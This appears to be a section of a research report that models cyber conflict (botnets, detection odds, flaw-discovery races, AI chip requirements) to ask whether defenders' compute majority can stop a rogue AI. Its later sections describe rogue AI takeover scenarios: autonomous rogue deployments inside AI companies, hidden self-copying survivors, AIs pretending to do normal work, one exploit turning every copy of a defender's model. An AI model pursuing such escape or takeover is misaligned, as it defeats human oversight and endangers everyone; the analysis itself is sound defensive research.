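The Mozi botnet survived without a controller. In late 2023, somebody, possibly Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities, sent its devices a program that replaced the malware and shut down its network activity. But Mozi's devices pass the malware and the addresses of other infected devices directly to each other, so those still infected could go on spreading it. Researchers had counted about 17,000 devices a day in 2022, and by 2025 the botnet was perhaps a quarter smaller.

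New targets also kept appearing. In September 2025, the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider jumped from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that people had connected more old equipment with well-known flaws. Removing Mozi from a device does little if the next device connected to the same line has the same flaw.

### CNA's model of hiding and detection

Criminal botnets can tolerate losing machines because they can replace them. But an intruder who wants something from one network has to stay hidden long enough to reach it. Spey and Rogozinski (2024) simulated this in *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* for CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy.

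Each side has teams that break into the other's network, a stock of weapons and a set of defensive tools. A team waits for one countdown to get in and for another to reach its target, which can be an enemy weapon, an enemy tool or a location that earns points. In every step inside the network, each tool has a chance p/w of detecting the team, where p is the quality of the tool and w is how hard the weapon is to detect. With n equally good tools, the chance of staying hidden for one step is

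h = (1 − p/w)ⁿ

A defender who detects a team can neutralise its weapon. This throws out every team using that weapon, and each has to start again with another one. Skilled teams can pause before each move to reduce their risk. The model assumes that pausing is much harder to detect than moving towards a target. This fits the idea that quiet hosts last longer than busy ones, but Spey and Rogozinski did not measure the difference.

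If h is constant, the chance that an intruder survives exactly t steps before being detected is

hᵗ(1 − h)

This becomes smaller as t rises, so detection is most likely at the first step. But the chance of detection at that step can still be small. If an intruder stays for 440 days on average, the chance of being caught on the first day is only 0.2%. So it doesn't follow that defenders catch most real intruders on the first day, as CNA claims in an article for general readers.

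Spey and Rogozinski compared this pattern with a public database of security incidents. They found 1,301 intrusions recorded as lasting a day or longer, although the groups in their table add up to only 1,245. About three quarters of those in the table lasted months or years. They fitted separate curves to the durations recorded in days, weeks, months and years, starting each curve at the most common duration in its group. R² ranged from 0.79 to 0.95.

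This supports the model only weakly. The fitted curves have the right shape, but the average for intrusions recorded in days is about three days, while the average for those recorded in years is about three years. A single constant chance of detection can't produce both. The chance must vary greatly across intruders and victims, so an intruder that has lasted a year is probably hard to find. It is then less likely than a newcomer to be detected tomorrow, even if its own risk has never changed. The database also leaves out undiscovered intrusions.

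Spey and Rogozinski's main finding is that intruders must be several orders of magnitude better at hiding than defenders are at detecting them. They considered an intruder who stays for two years on average and assumed that defenders check once every workday, which gives 440 checks. The intruder must then stay hidden in 99.77% of them. If defenders use five tools, each tool can have only about a 1 in 2,200 chance of detecting the intruder on a given day. With 100 tools, the chance for each falls to about 1 in 44,000.

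These ratios depend heavily on the assumptions. If defenders checked once a month, five tools could each have about a one in 120 chance of detecting the intruder at each check. Most intruders don't stay for two years, either. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a median of 14 days before detection in the intrusions it investigated in 2025, up from 11. If half of all intruders remain hidden for ten workdays, five tools can each have about a one in 73 chance of detection a day. Intruders do need to be hard to detect, but "several orders of magnitude" applies to very long stays with frequent checks.

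When each tool's chance of detecting an intruder is small, doubling the number of tools roughly doubles the daily chance of detection. The defenders' strength therefore grows in proportion to their numbers, not to the square of their numbers as in Lanchester's square law. Large numbers can even hurt the intruder, because defenders who find one team can throw out every team using the same weapon, whereas an army doesn't lose all its soldiers when the enemy finds one. Suppose 100 teams with the same weapon are in one network, and each has the two-year intruder's chance of staying hidden. The defenders have about a 20% chance each day of detecting at least one team, so on average they will neutralise the weapon and throw out all 100 within about a week.

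The simulations also suggested that attacking the enemy's weapons and tools wastes effort, and that teams should go straight for the points. Spey and Rogozinski acknowledge that this result comes partly from their rules, under which points decide the winner and can't be lost once earned. The model also doesn't let captured computers help capture others, which they would do in a worm outbreak.

### Ordinary computers and AI chips

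Almost any computer can send spam, but running a large AI model takes a lot of fast memory. The number of ordinary computers needed to match one data-centre server depends on the computers and on what the server is doing.

A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, according to the manufacturer's specifications. The RTX 5090, a top consumer graphics card, has 32 gigabytes, so it would take 20 gaming PCs with that card to hold a model that fills the server's memory. An office PC without such a card has to use its main memory, which is much slower. The eight H100s can together read about 27 terabytes a second from memory, while a typical recent office PC reads about 0.09 terabytes a second, so it would take about 300 office PCs to match the server's reading speed. Matching a server with newer chips would take more PCs.

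Emotet had about 40,000 active machines on an average day in 2019. If they had all been recent office PCs that did nothing else, their combined memory speed would have matched that of about 130 servers with eight H100s each. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the equivalent of 2,048 such servers.

Even this overstates what a botnet could do, because the machines have to exchange data constantly. *Agora* (2026) describes data-centre chips exchanging hundreds of gigabits a second with delays of a few millionths of a second. Conventional training also relies on identical chips and a stable set of machines that one operator owns. A botnet has slow links and mixed hardware, and its machines can disappear at any moment.

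*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) measured the effect of slow links on eight A100 chips training a small model together on long texts. Ordinary training ran more than 20 times slower over internet-grade links of 300 megabits a second than over links of 100 gigabits, so the eight chips together did less than half the work that each one did over the fast links. Compressing the data sent between the chips made training over the slow links much faster, and the resulting model was as good as one trained over fast links for the same number of steps.

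Running a finished model needs less communication than training one. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) divides a large model among consumer machines, each of which runs a few of its layers and passes the result on. But every token has to go through the whole chain before the next one can start. With 20 machines and a 30-millisecond delay between each machine and the next, a single AI agent would produce fewer than two tokens a second. The chain could serve many agents at once, which would raise its total output but not the speed of each agent.

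Cleanup makes long chains worse. If machines came and went as fast as Mozi's devices do, a chain of 20 would lose a machine about every two and a half hours. A smaller model that fits on one machine avoids both problems, and Guan and colleagues' worm used captured computers this way. A rogue AI that needed a leading model would find a few servers in a data centre much more useful than thousands of home computers.

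### When a host is like a troop

If a compromised host is still vulnerable after its owner cleans it, it behaves like territory that can change hands repeatedly. Conficker's reinfected hosts and Mozi's devices fit this description. The right starting point is then models of conversion, the SIS model and FlipIt, and the number of hosts each side holds depends on how fast each side retakes them. Destroying a botnet once achieves little if the attacker can soon rebuild it from the same machines.

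A compromised host is more like a soldier in Lanchester's models when the attacker loses it permanently and can't easily replace it. This happens when the owner removes the intruder and closes the way in, and the attacker has few other machines to turn to. Lanchester's treatment of losses is then more realistic, but his square law still doesn't fit, because most defended machines don't attack the attacker's machines.

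Ordinary computers are mostly like territory that can change hands. An attacker who loses one can take another, because there are many of them and their owners are often careless. Servers with AI chips are probably more like troops, which are hard to replace. These servers are scarce and expensive, so their owners have good reason to notice when somebody else is using them, and a rogue AI that lost a thousand of them might not find another thousand.

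## What more compute buys in the search for flaws

A side can use AI chips to run agents that search software for flaws. Defenders and attackers often search the same programs, because most organisations rely on the same operating systems, browsers and open-source components. A defender who finds a flaw can get a patch written, while an attacker can build an exploit for it. The side with more compute can search faster, so it should find most flaws first.

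### A race for 500 flaws

The following model is original, and nobody has tested it against data. Suppose a widely used program has 500 flaws, all equally easy to find. Defenders have 99% of the compute and an attacker has 1%. Both search at random, independently and with equal skill. Each day, the defenders have a 0.99% chance of finding a given flaw they haven't already found, and the attacker has a 0.01% chance.

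The attacker therefore has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a given flaw first, and it finds about five of the 500 before the defenders do. The chance that the defenders find every flaw first is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the attacker has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one first.

It can use such a flaw only until the defenders find it too. Suppose they patch every machine the moment they find a flaw. After t days, the attacker has found a given flaw with probability 1 − e^(−0.0001t), and the defenders have missed it with probability e^(−0.0099t). The expected number of flaws known to the attacker alone is

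K = 500 (1 − e^(−0.0001t)) e^(−0.0099t)

K rises as the attacker makes discoveries and falls as the defenders catch up. Setting its rate of change to zero gives e^(−0.0001t) = 0.99, which happens after about 100 days. At that point

K = 500 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 1.85

By then the defenders have found and patched 63% of the flaws, but there is still an 84% chance that the attacker knows of at least one they haven't found. The attacker is more likely than not to know of such a flaw from about day 16 to day 313.

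If both sides search ten times as fast, that period shrinks from about 300 days to 30. The attacker still finds five flaws first, and the peak is still 1.85, because both numbers depend only on the ratio of the two sides' search speeds. The defenders would need about 720 times the attacker's compute for an even chance of finding all 500 flaws first, and about 9,700 times for a 95% chance.

Under Lanchester's square law, a 99-to-1 majority in machines gives a 9,801-to-1 advantage in fighting strength, and 9,900 machines fighting 100 equally effective ones would lose about half a machine. The race to find flaws is much less favourable to the majority because an exploit isn't used up when it is used, so a single flaw can give the attacker every machine that runs the program. A 99-to-1 advantage therefore shortens the attacker's opportunities but doesn't ensure that there are none.

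Defenders can copy patches too, so one discovery can protect everybody, but only if they share it. If 99 owners each had as much compute as the attacker and kept their discoveries to themselves, each owner would find only half of the flaws before the attacker did.

### Slow patches, fewer flaws and blind spots

In reality, patches take time to write and install. If a patch reaches the machines L days after the defenders find the flaw, the attacker finds the flaw in time to use it with probability

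1 − 0.99 e^(−0.0001L)

| | Flaws the attacker finds in time to use | Most it can use at once, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate patching | 5.0 | 1.85 |
| Patching takes 30 days | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Patching takes 100 days | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| Patching takes 30 days, both sides search ten times as fast | 19.6 | 14.8 |

The last row shows that more compute on both sides can hurt the defenders. With 30-day patching, a tenfold increase triples the number of flaws the attacker can use, although the defenders' share of the compute hasn't changed. Each flaw stays usable for about 21 days on average instead of 104, but that helps little if the attacker can enter every machine on the first day. The table also leaves out attackers who learn of a flaw from its patch, who would make slow patching more harmful.

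Defenders do much better when there are fewer flaws. With immediate patching, the attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw before the defenders do is 99.3% with 500 flaws, about 40% with 50, and about 10% with 10.

Each side may also be unable to recognise some kinds of flaw. Suppose there are ten flaws that only the attacker's AI model can recognise. At its original speed, the attacker would need about 1,000 days on average to find the first of them, and with ten times the compute it would need 100. It could then use the flaw until an upgrade happened to remove it, and more compute wouldn't help the defenders find it. Flaws that only the defenders can find make less difference. Even if the attacker couldn't recognise half of the 500 flaws, it would have a 92% chance of finding at least one of the others first.

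The result also depends on how similar the two searches are. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, imagines a strong defensive agent that finds a million flaws and techniques and a weak attacking agent that finds a thousand. The attacker needs only one that the defender missed. If both draw at random from the same pool, and the defender's million make up 99.9% of it, the attacker still has a 63% chance of finding at least one of the rest. But if the stronger agent finds everything the weaker one does, the attacker has nothing that the defender missed. Defenders and attackers who use the same model may be closer to this second case.

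The defenders can also start searching before the software is released. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a future in which companies find and repair flaws automatically before software reaches its users. An attacker can't search a program until it has a copy. In the model with immediate patching, if the defenders search alone for 300 days before release, only about 26 of the 500 flaws remain, and the attacker's chance of finding at least one before the defenders do falls to 23%. With ten times the compute, the defenders would get the same result in 30 days. However, they can't get a head start on software already in use, and they may not get one on open-source software, because developers often publish the code as they write it.

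### Why growth may favour attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when both sides increase their investment in the same proportion. They expect attackers to benefit at first and defenders later. In their model of the search for zero-days, a program has N flaws, and A and D are the numbers that the attacker's and the defenders' efforts would uncover. The expected number that only the attacker knows is

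S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N

If there are ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker has on average 1.6 that the defenders haven't found. This average rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, and falls to 0.9 if each finds nine. With 500 flaws and a 99-to-1 ratio, it peaks at about 1.26, when the defenders have found half the flaws. This peak is lower than 1.85 because Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that searching doesn't get harder as fewer flaws remain.

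They derive the same pattern for other conflicts from four conditions that are jointly sufficient but not necessary. One condition is that an attack achieves almost nothing at a point the defenders fully cover. In the model, a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defenders find it. This is true by definition for zero-days, but a known flaw can stay useful, as EternalBlue did on machines without the patch.

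The defenders must also be able to cover every point if they invest enough. For software, this means that the supply of flaws must be limited and developers can't keep adding new ones. Suppose developers add one flaw a day to the program in the original model. With immediate patching, the number of flaws known only to the attacker settles at about 1 instead of falling to zero. If both sides searched ten times as fast, it would settle at about 0.1. More compute would therefore still help the defenders, but they could never stop searching.

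At lower levels of investment, the attacker must find gaps that the defenders have missed. This is likely if both sides search at random. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that a stronger correlation between the two sides' discoveries favours the defenders, and they suggest that automated tools might find the same flaws as each other more often than human experts do.

Finally, one gap must be enough for an attack to have some success. Many attacks need several flaws at once to get through several layers of protection. Suppose the 500 flaws are spread evenly over two layers and the attacker needs one in each. With immediate patching, its chance of having the flaws it needs at the peak falls from 84% to 36%. With five layers, it falls to about 0.3%. This may be the best reason to think that a large compute majority can keep attackers out, provided that the layers don't share flaws.

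Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defences could ever cover every point, because defenders can't fill the sky with interceptors. If the attacker doubles its missiles and the defender doubles its interceptors, twice as many missiles get through. Software would be more like missile defence if it had so many flaws that defenders could never find most of them.

The argument also assumes that defenders invest at all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes that assumption about many leading technology companies but not about every organisation. If attackers' tools improve and a hospital's defences don't, the hospital never reaches the stage that favours defenders.

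*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a model in which the order can be reversed. It compares the effect of an extra unit of attackers' AI with that of an extra unit of defenders' AI. Attackers' AI does harm directly and also reduces the benefit of defenders' AI. This reduction is zero when defenders have invested nothing and grows with their investment, so an early advantage for defenders can shrink. This seems more relevant to tools that detect intruders, which attackers can learn to evade, than to finding flaws, because an attacker's better AI can't bring back a flaw that defenders have properly removed.

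### Are flaws sparse or dense?

Flaws are sparse if there are so few that removing one noticeably hinders attackers, and dense if attackers can easily find another. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that attackers were unlikely to rediscover a flaw that defenders had found. If he was right, finding and removing flaws protects hardly anyone.

The evidence on rediscovery is mixed. RAND's rates differ from those of Herr and colleagues, and Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reported another estimate, from a model by the security researcher Katie Moussouris. Her model put the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find at 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature products. If 0.8% is the share of the flaws found by attackers that defenders had also found, and both sides search at random, then defenders had found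 only 0.8% of all the flaws in mature products.

But a low overlap doesn't prove that flaws are dense. If a program has 500 flaws and each side has found five, the expected overlap is 1%, yet a much larger search could still find nearly all of them. Rescorla's conclusion may have been right for the searches of 2005, but it may not hold for searches with far more compute.

A better test is how quickly discoveries slow down as the search continues. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, model the number of new flaws found per week after t weeks as

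R = C t^(−α)

C measures how fast the search starts, and α how quickly it slows down. The total approaches a limit if α is greater than 1, but keeps growing, more and more slowly, if α is less than 1. Lohn and Jackson give α values of 2 to 4 for a simple automated method that feeds a program randomly altered inputs, and about 0.4 for people in a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

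With α at 0.4, the total number of flaws found grows roughly as the amount of searching to the power 0.6. Ten times as much searching finds about four times as many flaws, and a side with 99 times the compute finds about 16 times as many. These figures assume that AI agents slow down at the same rate as people, which nobody has established.

This formula also gives the number of flaws that only the attacker knows, if the two sides search independently and defenders patch immediately. That number is what both sides would find together minus what the defenders would find alone. The next calculation, also original to this report, uses Lohn and Jackson's estimate of 6 for C. At the start, the defenders have done as much searching as the bounty hunters do in 99 weeks, and the attacker has done one week's worth. For comparison, the middle column gives results from the model with 500 equally findable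 flaws, starting at day 10.

| Searching by both sides | 500 equally findable flaws | Flaws that get harder to find but never run out |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 10 times as much | 1.85 | 3.8 |
| 100 times as much | 0.002 | 15 |

The starting amounts are arbitrary, so the columns can't be compared row by row; only the direction of change matters. If the supply of flaws is limited and all are equally easy to find, enough searching leaves the attacker with almost none. If flaws never run out, more compute on both sides keeps adding to the attacker's stock, even though the defenders always do 99% of the searching.

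Real programs contain a finite number of flaws, so discoveries must eventually slow down, as Lohn and Jackson acknowledge. But they saw no sign that human searchers were near that point. They warn that a more creative search could be counterproductive because it would keep finding flaws for defenders to deal with and attackers to exploit. They consider speed more useful than creativity for finding flaws before release.

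Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, is more optimistic about the long run. He expects AI to move the search for flaws from "sparse" to "dense", by which he means that searchers will find a larger share of the flaws, not that more flaws will exist. This would eventually favour defenders, but he expects a difficult transition in 2026 and 2027 because owners install patches slowly.

### Arguments on both sides

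Lohn reviewed the literature on whether cyber conflict favours attack or defence and collected nine arguments for each. According to the arguments for defence, defenders choose the software and layout of their networks, can monitor them, and can limit damage with backups and manual controls. They also outnumber attackers and share what they learn. Attackers have to get through every layer of defence, usually need time to do so, risk retaliation and rarely have the law on their side.

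Another argument is that defenders can run large models on their own machines with full access to their own data. An attacker inside a victim's network has to use the victim's computers or send data out, and either may expose it. Lohn points out that this constraint doesn't apply to the search for flaws in open-source software, which an attacker can do on its own machines. The attacker's smaller share of compute still slows that search, but owning the network gives defenders no further advantage.

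Attackers may need only one successful attempt. They choose the target, the time and the goal, and most targets are easy to find. Defenders have to keep their systems running while they install patches, and often need approval before they can act. They also repeat the same mistakes in many programs and depend on the same components. That shared dependence makes a single exploit very valuable, and a majority of the compute doesn't reduce it if all those machines run the same software.

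Lohn doesn't think AI will favour one side overall. It could help defenders find flaws and write safer code, possibly even programs mathematically proven to be secure. But it also lets developers write more code, which gives defenders more to protect. Lohn suggests AI would probably help attackers more if it made undiscovered flaws plentiful, and might help defenders more if it later made provably secure software practical.

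### What AI models found in 2026

Anthropic uses its AI model Claude Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source software for flaws. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. According to The Decoder, an earlier scan of more than 1,000 projects produced 23,019 findings, of which Mythos Preview itself rated 6,202 as high or critical severity.

Candidates can be false alarms, so Anthropic had six outside security firms check them. The firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 of those, or 94.2%. This is a partial check, since Anthropic chose the firms. The confirmed flaws include some that others had already reported and some that developers are unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code is hard to reach.

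Anthropic also gave about 50 partner organisations access to the model. Together they found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in one month, Techzine reported. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Its team considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

Anthropic reported that one of the flaws, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It also said the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser. These results suggest that earlier searches were far from finding every flaw, but they don't show whether a much larger search would find them all.

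A better model can make a large difference. VPN Central's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws* reports, citing Firefox maker Mozilla, that work with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, led to 22 security fixes, while the first evaluation of Mythos Preview led to 271, about 12 times as many. The two searches may have differed in size and method, so the model may not account for the whole increase. But if the older model could not recognise some of the 271 flaws, defenders with a lot of compute and only that model would have had the kind of blind spot described above.

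The best evidence from outside Anthropic is about how well the model exploits flaws, not how many it finds. According to Techzine, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish. Anthropic also cites the security company XBOW, which ran its own tests and called the model a significant improvement on existing ones. It cites two academic benchmarks of exploit development as well, on which the model performed best. These results make Anthropic's claims more credible, but a successful attack on a test network is weak evidence of how many undiscovered flaws real software contains.

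Estimating α for AI agents requires counts of the flaws that the same model finds at different computing budgets, and none of these figures provides them. Researchers could search the same program with one, ten and a hundred times the compute. If the number of new flaws levelled off, this would support the view that flaws are sparse, at least for that model. They would then need to check whether a stronger model found more.

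### Finding, fixing and installing

Finding a flaw is only the start. Of the 37,966 candidates, Anthropic knew of just 629 that the software's maintainers had patched:

| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

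The numbers don't form a single sequence, because Anthropic reported 3,225 flaws directly to maintainers without sending them to the outside firms. Some of these may be false alarms. Human review limits how many flaws Anthropic can report, and the company had not yet reported many confirmed ones for lack of capacity.

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. Futurum's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* gives an earlier count of 75 out of 530, or 14%, and a typical patching time of two weeks for serious bugs. If two weeks were typical of all reported flaws, maintainers should have patched a much larger share, unless most reports were very recent. The two-week figure may cover only flaws that had already been patched, which would leave out the slowest cases.

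This backlog is a risk. More than 4,000 reported flaws had no known patch. An attacker could find many of them by searching the same projects with a similar model, or could skip the search by stealing the list of reported flaws.

Software companies are publishing more patches. According to Anthropic, a recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many as usual. WeLiveSecurity counted 169 flaws in Microsoft's monthly patches for April 2026, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July. Only 208 of the June flaws were in Microsoft's own products, so flaws in those products may have increased less than the totals. Either way, owners have more patches to test and install.

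Compute can help defenders write patches faster, but this may not help much if attackers can write exploits just as fast. CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* summarizes Lohn and Jackson's work. In their model, if writing patches and exploits both became instantaneous, 30% more systems would be exposed after 100 days than without the new technology, because owners would still take time to install the patches. If owners instead installed patches five times as fast, the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities would fall by about 25%.

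Owners delay installing patches partly because a patch may disrupt their other systems. Lohn suggests that AI could help by testing patches and predicting such disruption. Defenders who already find flaws faster than they can fix them might therefore gain more from using extra compute this way than from searching for more flaws.

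## What a compute majority is worth against a rogue AI

People who want to keep AI under control run almost all of the world's computing power, so it is tempting to conclude that a rogue AI could not win a conflict against them. The argument has four premises:

1. Defenders control most of the relevant compute.
2. They can turn that compute into strength in a cyber conflict.
3. The stronger side wins.
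4. The compute stays on the defenders' side while the conflict lasts.

If all four are true, a rogue AI with a tenth of the compute loses. If one of them is only partly true, how safe that conclusion is depends on the model of conflict.

### A nine-to-one majority in six models

The table shows how effective each of the rogue AI's units must be, compared with one of the defenders' units, for the rogue AI to win. The last column gives the same figure for a larger majority.

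| Model | Defenders have 9 to 1 | Defenders have 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lanchester's square law | More than 81 times | More than 9,801 times |
| Lanchester's linear law | More than 9 times | More than 99 times |
| Aimed fire with capture | More than 9 times | More than 99 times |
| Conversion through random contact | More than 1 time | More than 1 time |
| Capture when only the rogue AI can hide | More than 0.9 times | More than 0.99 times |
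| Conversion with a threshold | No fixed figure; it wins if the threshold is above 90% | No fixed figure; it wins if the threshold is above 99% |

Under the square law, raising the defenders' majority from 9:1 to 99:1 makes their position 121 times as strong. With random contact, the larger majority gives them more time but doesn't change who wins. The ordinary epidemic models don't fit into the table because defended machines in them don't fight. In those models, the outcome depends on how many defended machines share the flaw. If defenders hold nine tenths of the machines and half of those share the flaw, an infection grows when its reproduction number is above 2.2.

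These figures show how the outcome depends on the assumptions, and they don't predict who would win. Each figure follows from rules about whether machines can find their targets and whether a beaten machine is lost or changes sides. Nobody has measured the per-unit effectiveness of either side. A real conflict would probably follow different rules at different times, with aimed attacks on known servers at first and a slow search for hidden intruders later.

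The figures also depend on what counts as a unit. In the earlier example of 9,000 H200s against 1,000 GB300s, the defenders had nine times as many chips but only 9/8 as many copies. If each loss removes one copy, under the square law the rogue AI's copies need to be only 1.27 times as effective as the defenders' to match them.

The recent growth in AI cyber ability gives a rough idea of how large a lead in effectiveness is plausible. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted as the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. If effectiveness grows in proportion to task length, which nobody has shown, a ninefold lead would mean being 15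 months ahead, and an 81-fold lead 30 months.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, cites estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. On the same assumption, defenders with only open models would face a rogue closed model 1.8 to 3.3 times as effective as their own. With a nine-to-one majority, they would still win under either of Lanchester's laws but lose under random contact.

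### Who controls the AI on the defenders' chips

The best reason to believe that defenders hold most of the compute is that it is divided among many companies. By Epoch AI's estimate, even an AI that took over all the compute OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used in 2025 would have had less than a third of the world's total for AI.

Chips help the defenders only if the AI running on them does what the defenders want. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot study of this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. Such agents would use the company's own chips, which a tally of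 compute shares would still count as the defenders'.

Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that the agents lacked the judgement and reliability to keep a rogue deployment going against a serious investigation. METR did not find that the agents could take over, but it warned that their means, motive and opportunity could all increase significantly within months.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could themselves end up with a majority of compute. He supposes that around 2036 a company develops an AI that can do any work a person could do remotely. Training such an AI takes far more compute than running it, so the company could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then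 earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip. Karnofsky concludes that AIs could defeat humanity even if they were no cleverer than people.

Karnofsky writes that what matters is "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". This is close to the premise that the stronger side wins, so he and the optimists disagree mainly about who belongs on each side. He puts all AIs on one side, including many that people would be trying to use for their own defence. If only one company's AIs went rogue, his test would favour the defenders. He asks readers to assume that AIs would coordinate against humanity and leaves the reasons to later posts, so his essay is more convincing about what such an alliance could do than about whether it would form.

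### Compute with other work to do

More compute makes defenders stronger, at least up to a point, because additional agents can search more code, test more patches and look for more intruders. But most chips are used for other work. Suppose that defenders have 90% of the compute and devote 1% of it to security, while a rogue AI has the other 10% and uses all of it in the conflict. The rogue AI then has about 11 times as much compute in the fight. To match it, defenders would have to devote a ninth of their compute to security.

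In an emergency, defenders could move chips from other work to defense, although a cloud company would have to interrupt its customers. The rogue AI couldn't use all its compute for attacks either, because it would need some to stay hidden and to replace machines it lost.

Keeping chips idle in reserve is not obviously safer. Karnofsky argues that a world with few AIs could be more dangerous in many ways, because an AI that copied itself would have little competition for server space.

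Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that an autonomous tank can do only so much damage before it runs out of fuel or ammunition, while a software agent can copy itself and keep attacking without supplies. This describes an exploit or a small worm well, but a large AI model needs scarce chips and a lot of electricity, even if its victims pay for both. If the owners of the hardware cut off either one, the model stops, much as a tank does without fuel.

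### One weakness in many copies

Battles usually wear down a majority gradually, but a shared weakness could remove it in one step. All copies of an AI model have the same weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so an attack that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, though the expert effort this took differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Those tests measured whether people could get a model to help with forbidden requests. Turning a defender's agents against their owner may be harder, but an attacker who managed it with one copy could then try the same attack on all of them.

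Suppose the defenders' 90% of compute is split equally among five AI models, and each model has a 10% chance of having a weakness that lets the rogue AI capture every machine running it. If the weaknesses are independent, there is a 41% chance that defenders lose at least one model's machines. They lose their majority if three or more models are captured, which has a 0.9% chance of happening. If all their machines ran the same model, the chance of losing their majority would be 10%. Using several models therefore makes defenders more likely to lose some machines but much less likely to lose their majority. The real benefit would be smaller, since companies train their models in similar ways and run them on much of the same software.

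The defenders' advantage also depends on whether the rogue AI can use the machines it takes. If it captures one model's machines, the advantage falls from 9:1 to 2.6:1, and under the square law the rogue AI would then need to be 6.6 times as effective as the defenders to match them. If it only disables those machines, the advantage falls to 7.2:1, and it would need to be 52 times as effective.

Defenders who don't work together can lose the advantage of a compute majority even before they lose any machines. If nine owners each have a tenth of the compute and the rogue AI has the rest, the square law implies that the AI must be 81 times as effective per machine to beat them together, but only nine times as effective to beat them one at a time. If there are instead 90 owners with 1% each, a rogue AI that is only as effective per machine as they are can beat them one at a time and still have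 about a third of its machines. Owners who share their findings avoid part of this problem, because each can use a patch that another has already tested.

### Patching, power and clean copies

Defenders can also make their majority worth more by improving monitoring, so that each defended machine finds intruders faster. Under random contact, this can change who wins.

Faster patching preserves more of the defenders' majority. Suppose the defenders start with nine times as many machines as the rogue AI, half of their machines share a flaw, and the rogue AI enters a tenth of the remaining vulnerable ones each day. If owners patch at the rate in the Almanac example, about 19% a day, the rogue AI ends up with about a quarter of all machines, and the defenders' advantage shrinks to about three to one. If they patch five times as fast, it shrinks only to about six to one.

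None of the models in the table includes the owners' control of electricity and network connections. Switching off a data centre stops every intruder in it, however effective they are. But the owner has to know which data centre to switch off, and loses the use of it too. Karnofsky accepts that people could drastically reduce the number of AIs by shutting down the few places with most of the servers. He expects the AIs to prepare for this by persuading people to rent property and servers for them, or by pretending to do their normal work on a company's servers. He thinks a fairly modest amount of property that people couldn't shut down would be enough for a huge population of AIs.

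Hidden copies are a problem even for defenders who find nearly all of them. Suppose 200 copies are running in separate places, and defenders have a 99% chance of finding each one. On average two survive, and the chance of finding all 200 is only 13%. Two survivors would not matter in a battle of attrition, but if they can copy themselves, they can start again. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) makes the same point about shutting down a single infected computer.

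Dubber and Lazar recommend investing in non-digital backups for critical infrastructure, to limit the damage a rogue AI could do. Such backups might also make owners more willing to disconnect their computers. If a water company can run its pumps by hand for a week, it can switch off its network while it looks for intruders without interrupting the water supply.

Rebuilding machines from clean copies removes even intruders that nobody has found. But it doesn't help if the fault is in the defenders' own AI model, because a model that has learned to work against its owners will do so again when they reinstall the same weights. The defenders would need an earlier version without the fault, or a different model.

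### Aligned AIs against rogue ones

The case for relying on a majority is strongest if most AIs are aligned, meaning they reliably do what their developers or users intend. Aligned AIs could then look for rogue ones and stop them. *Six thoughts on AI safety* argues optimistically that humanity could survive even a misaligned superintelligence. In the essay's discussion, one participant expects some AIs, hopefully a very small fraction, to be misaligned and concludes that some detection will always be necessary.

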